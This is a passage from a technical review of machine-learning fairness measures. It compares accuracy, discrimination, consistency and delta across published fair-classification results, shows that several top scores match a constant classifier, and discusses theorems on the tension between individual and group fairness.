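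Averaging over two attributes halves the weight on each. With three, each would have a weight of one third, and reaching the highest delta would no longer require closing a gap that affects a group making up more than a third of the population. The average can also hide an uneven result. When Raff and Sylvester protected only race, the discrimination score for race fell to 0.0020 but the score for gender rose to 0.0713. The average, 0.0367, was lower than the unprotected network's, even though the gap between women and men had widened. Delta fell to 0.5478, but only because accuracy fell by more than the average gap did. Protecting both attributes lowered the two scores to 0.0028 and 0.0034 and raised delta to 0.5949.

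### Delta as a selection rule

Delta's main merit is that it makes model selection simple and repeatable. Two analysts with the same candidates and validation data will choose the same model, apart from ties, and neither can favour a model because they like its balance of accuracy and fairness. Yadav and colleagues (2017) relied on this in *Stabilizing Adversarial Nets With Prediction Methods* when they compared two ways of training fair classifiers on Adult. Following Edwards and Storkey's procedure, they drew 100 random model designs and selected the one with the highest weighted delta at each value of t. They used the same selection rule for both training methods, so the rule could not favour either one.

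Hu and Rangwala, in *Metric-Free Individual Fairness with Cooperative Contextual Bandits*, show how much the rule for choosing a model's settings can matter. Their method trains a separate small network for each group and rewards the networks for correct predictions and for agreeing with each other. On the Adult dataset, the settings with the lowest discrimination score on validation data gave a test accuracy of 75.4% and a discrimination score of 0.0002. The consistency score was 0.9999, so the model made almost the same prediction for everyone. Choosing by delta instead raised accuracy to 81.7% and the discrimination score to 0.0077.

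On COMPAS, the model with the lowest discrimination was right only 47.7% of the time. One of its two networks, used alone, gave everybody the same prediction and was right about 47.5% of the time, so the opposite prediction would have been right about 52.5% of the time. Both of these constant classifiers have zero discrimination, so discrimination alone gives no basis for choosing between them. Delta is higher for the more accurate one, and selecting by delta led to a model with an accuracy of 62.5% and a discrimination score of 0.0145.

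Selecting a model by delta doesn't always rule out constant classifiers, though. On Heritage Health, both selection rules led to an LFR model with a discrimination score of 0 and a consistency score of 1.

Using accuracy as a tie-break solves part of the same problem. Raff and Sylvester report delta but do not use it to select a model. They save a model after each of 50 passes through the training data, choose the one with the lowest discrimination score on validation data, and use accuracy only to break ties. In the cohort this leads to the same choice as delta, a tie between *Group cut-offs* and *Least qualified added*. But this rule would select a model with an accuracy of 0.60 and a discrimination score of 0.001 over one with 0.80 and 0.002, which few people would want, even though the second model has a much higher delta.

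With little validation data, a model chosen by delta may have a lower delta on the test data than one chosen by another measure. Hu and Rangwala describe setting aside 15% of each dataset for validation, which is about 150 people in German credit. On that dataset, the LFR model they chose by delta had a test delta of 0.644, while the one they chose by lowest discrimination had 0.667. The same happened with their own method and a third one. With so few people, the highest delta among many candidates may be due more to chance than to a better model. Edwards and Storkey reduced this problem by repeating the whole procedure on five random splits of the data, with validation sets of about 5,000 people for Adult.

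## What published results show when the measures are read together

The best-known results for these measures date from 2013 to 2018. Researchers still re-run the methods from those years, but the results don't show how well current methods perform. Several of the best scores match what a constant classifier would get, which is easy to miss when looking at one measure at a time.

### The 2013 experiment

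Zemel and colleagues compared LFR with three other methods. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability, was a baseline with no protection against discrimination. Regularised logistic regression, from Kamishima and colleagues (2011), adds a penalty when the predictions carry information about the protected attribute. Fair naive Bayes is Kamiran and Calders' method of changing training labels, which they tried in four variants.

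They presented the test results for both selection rules, lowest discrimination and highest delta, as bar charts. Raff and colleagues later put numbers for the models with the highest delta in a table:

| Method | German: accuracy | German: discrimination | Adult: accuracy | Adult: discrimination | Health: accuracy | Health: discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.6790 | 0.1273 | 0.6787 | 0.1892 | 0.7547 | 0.1064 |
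| Regularised logistic regression | 0.5953 | 0.0111 | 0.6758 | 0.0264 | 0.7212 | 0.0174 |
| Fair naive Bayes | 0.6888 | 0.0574 | 0.7847 | 0.0136 | 0.6878 | 0.1200 |
| LFR | 0.5909 | 0.0042 | 0.7023 | 0.0006 | 0.7365 | 0.0000 |

Zemel and colleagues concluded that LFR could bring discrimination close to zero and still be fairly accurate. Their results clearly support the claim about discrimination, which is lowest with LFR on all three datasets. LFR also has the highest consistency (0.9408 on German credit, 0.8108 on Adult and 1.0000 on Health), which they thought was probably due to the part of the training objective that preserves information about the original records.

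The second half is more doubtful. Fair naive Bayes has a higher delta than LFR on German credit (0.631 against 0.587) and Adult (0.771 against 0.702), so LFR leads on delta only on Health. LFR's accuracy is below the majority share on every dataset, as is every other accuracy in the table except that of fair naive Bayes on Adult. Soft scores may explain much of this shortfall, because they can lower accuracy without changing any decision.

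"Learning Fair Representations" also tested whether one recoding could serve several purposes. It trained LFR to predict income on Adult, then used the recoded data to predict age. Compared with a linear model trained on the original records, accuracy fell by less than 7% and discrimination by more than 97%. The paper gave no figure for a constant guess, so it is hard to tell how much information about age the recoding kept.

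### The fair forest

An ordinary decision tree repeatedly splits people into smaller groups, each time using the feature that best separates positive outcomes from negative ones. Raff and colleagues subtract from each possible split's score a measure of how well it separates the protected group from the unprotected group, so the tree avoids features that predict both the outcome and group membership. A fair forest combines many such trees. Raff and colleagues report inconsistency, which is one minus the consistency score, so 0 is best.

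| Dataset | Majority share | Fair forest: accuracy | Discrimination | Inconsistency | Ordinary forest: accuracy | Discrimination | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.70 | 0.7000 | 0 | 0 | 0.6970 | 0.0059 | 0.0020 |
| Adult | 0.752 | 0.7530 | 0 | 0 | 0.8501 | 0.3038 | 0.3944 |
| Health | about 0.85 | 0.8474 | 0 | 0 | 0.8472 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |

The fair forest's discrimination score is zero, so its delta equals its accuracy: 0.7000, 0.7530 and 0.8474. Its delta is higher than that of every method from 2013 on German credit and Health, and only fair naive Bayes did better on Adult. Raff and colleagues present the results as state of the art.

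A classifier that gave everyone the majority outcome would also get these scores. The paper contains no individual predictions to confirm that the fair forest did this, but the evidence is strong. On German credit, an accuracy of 0.7000 means 700 correct predictions out of 1,000, which is also the number of good credit risks. A forest that refused anyone could get 700 right only if it refused equal numbers of good and bad risks.

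Raff and colleagues then repeated the experiment, protecting each feature in turn. On German credit and Health, discrimination fell to zero for every feature, and accuracy was the same every time. They took this as a sign that the method works for any attribute. But if the forest were using the remaining features, its accuracy should vary between runs, whereas a constant classifier has the same accuracy whichever feature is protected.

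A tree can split the data without changing any decision. Their charts of feature importance show that the fair trees for German credit did split the data, with housing replacing the status of the applicant's current account as the most important feature. But if 80% of homeowners and 60% of tenants are good risks, a tree that splits on housing still approves both groups. When Raff and colleagues predicted the number of days in hospital instead of a yes or no, the fair forest's inconsistency was 0.14, so its numerical predictions did vary between similar patients.

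The inference also explains why the fairness penalty seemed to improve accuracy. The ordinary forest was already close to constant on German credit and Health, and its accuracy was slightly below the majority share. Predicting the majority outcome for everyone would get three more predictions right on German credit. On Adult, the fair forest probably became constant only when sex was the protected feature. Discrimination reached zero only for that feature, and accuracy averaged about 0.80 across all the protected features.

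### GRAD, VFAE and ALFR

GRAD, Raff and Sylvester's method, is a neural network whose shared layers feed two branches, one that predicts the outcome and one that predicts the protected attribute. Training reverses the second branch's error signal before it reaches the shared layers, which pushes them to discard information about the attribute. The GRAD-Pred version predicts the outcome directly, while GRAD-Auto first learns to reconstruct the features.

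On Adult, GRAD-Pred has an accuracy of 0.7543, a discrimination score of 0.0000 and a consistency score of 1.0000, the same pattern as the fair forest. On Health, GRAD-Auto has the same discrimination and consistency scores, with an accuracy of 0.8491. The pattern is weaker on German credit, where GRAD-Pred's consistency is 0.9705, so its predictions cannot all be the same.

Keeping the training pass with the lowest discrimination favours a constant classifier, which could lose only to another model with zero discrimination. The GRAD paper also reports that GRAD was five percentage points more accurate on Adult than the same network without protection, and suggests that the protected attribute may allow overfitting. But the unprotected network's accuracy was only 0.7022, about five points below the share of the majority class, so always predicting that class would have brought the same improvement.

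Raff and Sylvester also list results for two other neural methods. The Variational Fair Autoencoder (VFAE) of Louizos and colleagues learns a compressed version of each record and penalises differences between the two groups' distributions of compressed records. Adversarial Learned Fair Representations (ALFR), from Edwards and Storkey, trains one network to recode the data and a second, the adversary, to predict each person's group from the recoded data. The table ranks the results for Adult by delta. A dash means no consistency score is available.

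| Method on Adult | Accuracy | Discrimination | Delta | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFR | 0.8251 | 0.0010 | 0.8241 | – |
| Fair naive Bayes | 0.7847 | 0.0136 | 0.7711 | 0.5634 |
| GRAD-Pred | 0.7543 | 0.0000 | 0.7543 | 1.0000 |
| Fair forest | 0.7530 | 0 | 0.7530 | 1 |
| Best constant classifier | 0.752 | 0 | 0.752 | 1 |
| VFAE | 0.8129 | 0.0708 | 0.7421 | – |
| LFR | 0.7023 | 0.0006 | 0.7018 | 0.8108 |
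| Ordinary forest | 0.8501 | 0.3038 | 0.5463 | 0.6056 |

Only ALFR and fair naive Bayes clearly beat the constant classifier. GRAD-Pred and the fair forest are at most 0.002 above it, and the majority class's share could easily vary by that much between test sets.

ALFR has by far the strongest result, with accuracy seven points above the majority share and almost no discrimination. Its result is also the hardest to verify. Raff and Sylvester copied the published figures for VFAE and ALFR after failing to replicate either. Edwards and Storkey had used their own random splits of the data, so the ALFR figure does not come from the 2013 test set. They knew that a constant recoding would defeat the adversary, and their training objective also penalises errors in predicting the outcome.

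Fair naive Bayes does well on delta but has the lowest consistency in the table, at 0.5634. This is poor, because assigning decisions at random would give an expected consistency of at least 0.5. An analyst who looked only at accuracy and discrimination would miss this.

The ordinary forest is the most accurate method but has by far the lowest delta. It correctly classifies about ten more people in every hundred than the constant classifier, but its discrimination score is about three times as large as that gain. VFAE correctly classifies six more people in every hundred than the constant classifier, but its discrimination score also outweighs the gain, so its delta is slightly lower than the constant classifier's.

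### What soft scores do to accuracy

LFR's predictions are soft scores, and the 2013 accuracy formula gives them partial credit. A model that gives everyone the base rate p as their score has an accuracy of

p × p + (1 − p) × (1 − p) = 1 − 2p(1 − p)

In the cohort of ten, where four applicants repay, scoring everyone 0.4 gives an accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.6 for *Refuse everyone*. The table compares constant scores like this one with LFR's published results.

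| Dataset | Majority share | Accuracy of giving everyone the base rate | LFR's accuracy | LFR's consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.5909 | 0.9408 |
| Adult | 0.752 | 0.63 | 0.7023 | 0.8108 |
| Health | about 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.7365 | 1.0000 |

On Health, LFR almost certainly gave every patient nearly the same score. With 15% of patients admitted, a constant score of about 0.16 would match LFR's accuracy, its discrimination score of zero and its perfect consistency. LFR can't have predicted the same hard 0 or 1 for everyone, because its accuracy would then be about 0.85 or 0.15.

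If so, the 2013 consistency results probably did not come from the paper's incorrect formula. With five neighbours and a constant score of 0.16 for everyone, that formula would give a consistency of about 0.87, not 1.

A threshold of 0.5 would turn these scores into a prediction that nobody will be admitted, which is right about 85% of the time. Comparisons between LFR and methods that make hard decisions can therefore be misleading. Raff and Sylvester describe GRAD as significantly better than LFR on Health because its accuracy is 11 points higher, but applying a threshold to LFR's scores might have closed the whole gap.

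LFR's accuracy on Adult, by contrast, is well above that of a constant soft score. Its consistency is 0.81, so similar people received different scores.

German credit is the uncertain case because the accuracy is close to what a constant score would give, but the consistency score is below 1, so the scores must vary somewhat. Even small variations can matter. Suppose a model gave every good risk a score of 0.71 and every bad risk 0.69. Its accuracy by the 2013 formula would be 0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0.31 = 0.59, almost the same as LFR's, and its discrimination score would be about 0.003. A lender using these scores would make no mistakes with a threshold of 0.7, but would approve everyone with a threshold of 0.5. There is no evidence that LFR ranked applicants this well, but only the individual predictions could rule it out.

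### Later runs of LFR

Louizos and colleagues, who include Zemel, give the most direct report of constant predictions. They compared VFAE with their own version of LFR, which had 50 prototypes. On Health, they found that every classifier seemed to predict the majority class for every patient, which they attributed to the low rate of admissions. But on Adult, their version of LFR had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination of the methods they tested. Edwards and Storkey found that LFR was sensitive to its settings and starting values and "could often stick during training", but they got good results after enough attempts.

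In *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*, Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) used LFR to transform three datasets before training any classifier. On German credit, LFR made all 1,000 labels positive, which gave a consistency score of 1 and a parity gap of 0. The number of positive labels fell from 11,687 to 4,664 on Adult and from 2,795 to 161 on COMPAS. Oldfield and colleagues warn that such extreme changes could make the data unusable. They also write that LFR often removed all the positive labels on Adult and COMPAS, which overstates the drop in their own figures.

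The COMPAS result shows how a shortage of positive labels can look like fairness. The difference between the two groups' rates of positive labels fell from 0.135 to 0.008, but the ratio of the rates barely changed, from 0.788 to 0.786. One group was still about a fifth less likely to have a positive label, and the difference shrank only because positive labels had become rare in both groups.

The consistency score is also 1 on Adult and COMPAS, although their labels are not all the same. This is probably because the software looked for neighbours in the recoded data, where LFR may have moved very different people to the same point. Oldfield and colleagues built their framework on AIF360, whose demonstration of LFR computes consistency on the transformed dataset. The demonstration's only automatic check is that consistency on the test data has risen, and a constant classifier would pass it.

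*An Experimental Study on Fairness-aware Machine Learning for Credit Scoring Problems* (2024) reports results for four standard classifiers on credit data recoded with AIF360's version of LFR. With a neural network on the German credit data, accuracy was 0.6967, the gap in approval rates between men and women was 0, and balanced accuracy was exactly 0.5, which is what every constant classifier gets. The study calls this combination the top performer on fairness but notes its low balanced accuracy.

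The same pattern appeared for LFR with a nearest-neighbour classifier on a second dataset and with a neural network on a third. On the third, accuracy was 0.9128, which would look excellent if the balanced accuracy of 0.5 were not also reported. In the other 13 combinations of LFR and a classifier, across four datasets, approval rates differed between the sexes, so those classifiers were not constant.

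AIF360's default settings may contribute to such collapses. They set the weight on group parity, A_z, to 50 and the weight on prediction, A_y, to 1. Zemel and colleagues tried values of A_z only up to 10, but they also tried values of A_y as low as 0.1, so a few of their settings gave parity a similar weight relative to prediction.

In the 2013 formula, the prediction error is a sum over everyone in the training data. The training log in AIF360's demonstration shows an error of about 0.45 for 34,189 people, which must be an average. If the 2013 code followed the printed formula, the same weights would make parity count for far more in AIF360 than in the 2013 code.

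That demonstration uses a much lower parity weight of 2, and its model does not appear to have collapsed. Its average prediction error is 0.45, whereas predicting the base rate for everyone in Adult would give an error of about 0.55 on the same scale, so the model had learned something about income. This fits the idea that a heavy parity weight causes collapse, but nobody has shown that it caused the collapses in 2024 and 2025.

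Other researchers ran LFR and found no sign of constant predictions. *Learning Representational Disparities* (2025) reports that LFR produced wide variation in individual probabilities, with large increases for many people and large decreases for many others. In *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (2019), LFR was not competitive even on statistical parity and consistency. A constant classifier would have scored perfectly on both, so LFR must have failed in some other way.

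Lahoti and colleagues chose their models by both consistency and AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A constant classifier has an AUC of 0.5, so it could not be mistaken for a useful model. LFR did better than every other method except theirs, which was more consistent and had an equal or higher AUC.

Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) ran the largest re-test, reported in *10 Years of Fair Representations*. They tested eight methods, including LFR and VFAE, on six datasets, training about 225,000 models and choosing the settings by AUC. The methods were about equally good at combining accuracy with low discrimination. The researchers then used automated searches to find the best model for predicting the protected attribute from the recoded data. For LFR, these models did well above chance at many or all settings, whereas the 2013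 test, which used a single simple predictor, had suggested that most of this information was gone.

One proposed explanation for many of the results above is that a weak classifier looks relatively fair when the outcome is correlated with the protected attribute, because it picks up less of the difference between the groups. Low discrimination may therefore mean that a method has removed information about the groups or that it has learned little about the outcome.

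Comparing each result with a constant classifier would reveal the most extreme cases, in which a method gives everyone the same prediction. Such a method will usually look like a large improvement in fairness if it is compared only with the original model, which has no fairness method applied. Few researchers have used a constant classifier as a baseline. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of the field, found only four publications that did, while 254 of 308 experiments used the original model.

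## Where the measures conflict

No rule for the cohort of ten ranks first on all four measures. The last column of the table shows how many times the decision switches between approval and refusal along the line from applicant 10 to applicant 1.

| Rule | Accuracy | Discrimination score | Consistency (k = 2) | Delta | Switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.6 | 1 |
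| Group cut-offs | 0.8 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.8 | 5 |
| Refuse everyone | 0.6 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Least qualified added | 0.8 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 2 |

*One cut-off* has the highest accuracy, *Refuse everyone* has the highest consistency, and *Group cut-offs* and *Least qualified added* tie for the highest delta. On these numbers alone, an analyst could discard only *Group cut-offs*, because *Least qualified added* equals it on three measures and beats it on consistency. Yet *Group cut-offs* approves the two best applicants in each group, while *Least qualified added* approves the two worst applicants in the cohort.

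The number of switches explains this. With k = 2, each switch lowers the consistency score by 0.1, because the two applicants beside it each have one neighbour with a different decision. A switch near the end of the line can lower the score by another 0.05. The number of switches does not depend on whether the approved applicants are good customers.

Requiring parity also lowers the maximum consistency. Any rule that approves some applicants and refuses others has at least one switch, so its consistency is at most 0.9. A rule with exactly one switch approves everyone above or below some line, which in this cohort always means approving unequal numbers from the two groups. A rule with parity therefore needs at least two switches, so its consistency is at most 0.8. One rule that reaches 0.8 approves applicants 4 to 7 and refuses the three best, which makes it wrong about six of the ten applicants.

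### Accuracy against discrimination

When two groups have different base rates, a classifier that makes no mistakes reproduces the difference. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, worked out how much error a smaller gap requires. (A journal version followed in 2022.) Let e₁ and e₀ be the error rates in the protected and unprotected groups, B the gap between their base rates and D the discrimination score. Then

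e₁ + e₀ ≥ B − D

The proof compares each group's approval rate with its base rate. Each wrong prediction changes the number of approvals in a group by one, so the two rates differ by at most the group's error rate, which is e₁ for the protected group and e₀ for the unprotected group. The groups' approval rates differ by at most D, so the difference between their base rates, B, is at most e₁ + D + e₀. The argument also works for soft scores if one measures error by the 2013 formula.

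In the cohort, B is 0.4.

| Rule | Error rate, unprotected | Error rate, protected | Sum | B − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Group cut-offs | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Refuse everyone | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Least qualified added | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Three of the rules make the fewest errors possible given their discrimination scores. *Refuse everyone* makes twice as many, because its approval rate of zero is below both base rates. The bound does not determine which group the errors fall in. *Group cut-offs* divides them evenly between the groups, while *Least qualified added* puts all of them in the protected group. At parity, at least one group must have an error rate of B/2 or more.

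Overall accuracy is less sensitive, because it weights the groups by size. If the smaller group makes up a share w of the population, the bound implies only that the overall error is at least w(B − D). For German credit at parity, this minimum is 0.19 × 0.149, or about 0.028. The classifiers with published results on that dataset are wrong about 30% of the time, so a minimum of 3% hardly restricts them.

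Zhao and Gordon's experiment on the Adult dataset has similar slack. They trained a neural network to predict income and added an adversary that predicts a person's sex from the network's last hidden layer. Then they raised the weight on defeating the adversary. The base rates are 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, so the difference between them, B, is 0.197.

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Sum of group error rates | Discrimination score | B − D |
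|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 | 0.165 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 | 0.169 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 5 cut the discrimination score by 0.157 and added only 0.020 to the sum of the error rates. The network was already making many mistakes, so it could presumably narrow the gap mostly by exchanging some of them for others. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 was a poor tradeoff, since it cut the discrimination score by only 0.004 and added 0.035 to the overall error.

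The bound also applies to a vendor who works from data that an impartial party has recoded. Zhao and Gordon prove a version that replaces D with the total variation distance between the two groups' recoded data. This distance is the largest difference between the groups' chances of falling into any given set of records, and no classifier that uses only the recoded data can have a higher discrimination score. If the impartial party makes the groups indistinguishable, each vendor's error rates on the two groups must add up to at least the base-rate gap for whatever that vendor wants to predict.

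A second, more encouraging theorem in the same paper puts an upper limit on the difference between the two groups' error rates. The limit is low if the groups' data look alike, outcomes are nearly predictable within each group, and the best rule is almost the same for both. On the Adult dataset, though, the difference fell only from 0.115 without the adversary to 0.112 at the highest weight.

All these errors are disagreements with the recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. Suppose applicants 5 and 3 really repaid, but a clerk who was stricter with their group recorded them as defaulters. Three in five people in each group then repay, so the true B is 0 and parity requires no errors. Approving applicants 10, 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3 would be correct for everyone, but the accuracy of that rule measured against the records would be 0.8. The true accuracy of *One cut-off* would also be 0.8, no better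 than that of *Group cut-offs*. The inequality holds for both the true and the recorded outcomes, but each set has its own base rates, and the four measures use only the recorded outcomes.

### When similar treatment brings parity

The Lipschitz condition limits the difference between two people's chances to the distance between them. If a classifier obeys it, the gap between two groups' average chances is at most the Earthmover distance between the groups. For groups of equal size, this is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by matching each member of one group with a member of the other. Each pair's chances differ by at most the distance between the partners, so the groups' average chances differ by at most the average of those distances. Dwork and colleagues prove that some classifier reaches this limit, provided that no two people are more than 1 apart.

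In the cohort, one best pairing is 10 with 7, 9 with 5, 8 with 3, 6 with 2, and 4 with 1. The partners are 3.8 points apart on average, or 0.38 if each point counts as 0.1. A lottery that gives each applicant a chance equal to one tenth of their credit score has exactly this discrimination score. *One cut-off* has a higher score, 0.4, so it must break the condition.

Treating similar people similarly guarantees near parity between two groups only if their distributions are nearly the same under the chosen distance. If they are not, the condition permits a gap between the groups but does not require one, since a classifier that gives everyone the same result always satisfies it.

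A high consistency score does not limit the discrimination score. The lender who approved six applicants with a credit score of 7 and refused six with a credit score of 6 had a consistency score of 1. If all the approved applicants are unprotected and all the refused applicants are protected, the discrimination score is also 1, whereas the Lipschitz condition would limit it to the Earthmover distance between the two groups, 0.1.

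Dwork and colleagues use loan advertising to show what can go wrong when the groups are far apart. The protected group is a tenth of the population, and nine in ten of its members are in a low-credit cluster, together with an equal number of people from outside the group. The high-credit cluster sees an advertisement with better terms. A hostile vendor could replace the low-credit cluster's advertisement with one designed to drive customers away, losing 90% of the protected group but only 10% of everyone else. The Lipschitz condition would allow this because the clusters are far apart. Requiring parity as well would create a different problem if the whole protected group were in the low-credit cluster. The vendor would then have to treat the two clusters almost identically, so credit scores would hardly affect which advertisement people saw.

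"Fairness Through Awareness" proposes keeping parity and relaxing the Lipschitz condition between groups, but not within them. A related option is to change the distance so that the strongest members of one group count as similar to the strongest members of the other. The paper connects this with the view that existing measures miss potential that people could not develop because of unequal access to resources.

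### What the incompatibility theorem says

*Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that, under common conditions, individual and group fairness cannot hold together "except in trivial cases". It cites a narrower theorem that Xu and Strohmer proved in *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024).

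The theorem is about the smallest adjustment, measured by mean squared change, that gives all groups the same distribution of a model's numerical predictions. The adjustment is made after training and may use each person's group. When each prediction is a single number and there are two groups of equal size, this adjustment moves people with the same rank in their own group to the midpoint between their predictions.

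Xu and Strohmer assume that the original predictions depend on group membership, that each group's predictions are continuously distributed, and that the adjustment covers every possible prediction for every group. They conclude that the adjusted predictions violate the Lipschitz condition for any constant, and that so does every optimal compromise that goes only part of the way to parity.

The proof needs only two people from different groups who have the same original prediction. The distance between them is 0, because the distance ignores group membership. Their results may differ by at most some multiple of that distance, so they must be the same. But the adjustment has to treat the groups differently, so for some original prediction it gives the two people different results.

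The theorem depends heavily on the third assumption. Applying the adjustment to the cohort's lottery gives applicants 10 and 7 a chance of 0.85 each, 9 and 5 a chance of 0.70, 8 and 3 a chance of 0.55, 6 and 2 a chance of 0.40, and 4 and 1 a chance of 0.25. Applicant 8 then has a much lower chance than applicant 7, which breaks the usual condition. But a constant of 4.5 would permit all these differences, because no two of the ten applicants share a credit score. The theorem applies once the lender also needs a rule for, say, a protected applicant with a score of 8.

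Parity and the Lipschitz condition can also coexist without a constant classifier. For example, each applicant's chance could be one tenth of the distance between their credit score and 5.5. The five chances in each group are then 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, so parity is exact, and no two applicants' chances differ by more than the distance between them. The rule doesn't use group membership. But it is absurd, because applicant 1 has as good a chance as applicant 10, and its accuracy of 0.59 by the 2013 formula is slightly worse than that of *Refuse everyone*. Xu and Strohmer exclude useless solutions, such as constants and pure noise, by requiring the adjustment to be optimal, so the conflict they describe is between parity, the Lipschitz condition and usefulness.

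The theorem doesn't cover hard decisions, which take only the values 0 and 1. It also requires more than a discrimination score of 0, which only requires the groups to have equal average predictions.

A looser version of individual fairness is easier to reconcile with parity. It requires that people less than ε apart receive predictions less than δ apart, so two people with the same record may still get somewhat different results. Xu and Strohmer show that full parity is compatible with this requirement when L ≤ (δ − ε)/2, where L is the largest change the adjustment makes to anyone's prediction. Two people who start ε apart can each move by L, so they end up at most ε + 2L apart. If L is larger than (δ − ε)/2, the adjustment can still go a fraction (δ − ε)/(2L) of the way to parity.

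In practice the allowance may have to be large. In one linear regression predicting law students' grade averages, with race as the protected attribute, the estimate of L was 0.959. To guarantee full parity, δ would have to exceed ε by about 1.92 on the scale of the predicted grades. This is a worst-case figure, based partly on the most extreme prediction in the sample, so most students' predictions would change less.

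### Two experiments

*Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* reports that the two kinds of measure moved in opposite directions in an experiment that wasn't trying to improve either. The experiment tested anonymisation, which protects privacy by replacing exact values with broad categories and deleting some records. Under k-anonymity, the best-known form, each record must be identical to at least k − 1 others (this k is unrelated to the number of neighbours). The researchers anonymised Adult, COMPAS and ACSIncome, a newer set of census data on income, and trained XGBoost, a tree-based model, on 80% of each. They repeated every experiment 40 times.

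On the Adult dataset, the gap between men and women in positive predictions rose from 0.38 without anonymisation to almost 0.68 at k = 100. Among people whose actual outcome was positive, the gap rose from 0.2 to nearly 0.8. This is an increase by a factor of about four, although the abstract describes deterioration by "up to four orders of magnitude". But the average difference between neighbours' predictions, weighted by similarity, fell almost to zero once k reached 10.

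The other individual measures give less support to the first half of the paper's title. One of them, the largest difference in predictions relative to distance, got worse for k between 2 and 50. The paper treats a fall in another, agreement between neighbours, as an improvement, but the printed formula counts identical predictions, so a fall would mean neighbours agreed less often. Either the formula or the interpretation must be wrong.

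Anonymising the cohort can produce such a split. Suppose the lender sees only whether a credit score is above 5, so that each record is identical to four others. Four of the five applicants in the upper band repay and nobody in the lower band does, so the lender approves the whole upper band. Applicant 6, who is unprotected, now also gets a loan, which raises the discrimination score from 0.4 to 0.6. The consistency score rises from 0.9 to 1 if the analyst looks for neighbours in the anonymised records, where everyone in a band is identical, but stays at 0.9 if the analyst uses the original records. The researchers evaluated their models on anonymised test data and warn that the gains come mainly from making people's features more alike and may not be "genuine improvements in equitable treatment".

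*On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* describes a method that aims to achieve both. The method represents people as points in a network and links those whose predictions should agree. Sheaf diffusion then makes the linked predictions more similar. Links between near neighbours promote individual fairness, while other patterns of links promote group fairness. Developers can apply the process before, during or after training.

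In the simplest case, where every link requires equal predictions for the people it joins and the links connect everybody, a model can satisfy all the links only by giving everyone the same prediction. A useful model has to leave some links unsatisfied. The researchers therefore tested a grid of settings on simulated data and standard benchmarks to find the Pareto frontier, the settings that can't be improved on one measure without doing worse on another. They describe the results as satisfactory on both accuracy and fairness.

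One of their group measures, as printed, could hide a conflict. It is meant to average the groups' gaps in false positive and false negative rates, but the printed formula adds the two differences before taking the absolute value. A classifier that favours one group usually gives it more false positives and fewer false negatives, so the differences partly cancel. For *Group cut-offs*, the gaps are 0.25 and 0.33, so the average should be 0.29, but the printed formula gives 0.04.

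### Opposed principles or blunt measures

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual and group measures can serve the same two principles: consistency, the idea that like cases deserve like treatment, and egalitarianism, the idea that people should not suffer for circumstances beyond their control. Binns attributes the apparent conflict to applying the measures without saying what caused the differences between the groups.

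If the differences between the groups come from personal choices, Binns would measure similarity by people's raw features. The matching group measure is equal calibration, which requires a given prediction to be equally reliable in both groups. If the differences come from unjust structures, Binns would adjust the similarity measure to compensate for the disadvantage, and the matching group measure is statistical parity. Raw similarity and parity conflict because they rest on opposite assumptions about whether the differences are fair. Two group measures can conflict for the same reason, as calibration and equal false positive rates do in the dispute over COMPAS.

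The argument holds for the cohort. Under the first assumption, *One cut-off* passes both tests. In both groups, everyone it approves repays and everyone it refuses defaults, and its consistency on raw scores is 0.9. Under the second, suppose the lender concludes that disadvantage has lowered each protected applicant's credit score by four points, and adds those points back. Applicants 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1 now count as 11, 9, 7, 6 and 5. A single cut-off at 9 then approves applicants 10, 9, 7 and 5, the same applicants as *Group cut-offs*. The table gives ranges for the adjusted scores because some applicants have several equally near neighbours.

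| Rule | Discrimination score | Consistency, raw scores | Consistency, adjusted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cut-off | 0.4 | 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.80 |
| Group cut-offs | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Least qualified added | 0 | 0.75 | 0.15 to 0.55 |

After the adjustment, *Group cut-offs* has a much higher consistency score than *Least qualified added*, so its poor score on raw data is due as much to the similarity measure as to the rule. The adjustment also cuts the Earthmover distance between the groups from 0.38 to 0.06, so any rule that satisfies the Lipschitz condition on the adjusted scores is close to parity.

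But four points happens to be an adjustment that lets a single cut-off produce parity. If the evidence supported only two, the protected applicants would count as 9, 7, 5, 4 and 3, and a single cut-off at 9 would approve two unprotected applicants and one protected one. Parity would again require treating applicants differently when they are similar even after the adjustment. Binns discusses the two ends of a spectrum, and most real disputes probably fall somewhere between them. Binns acknowledges that decision-makers will find it hard, both empirically and politically, to agree on how much of a difference is unjust.

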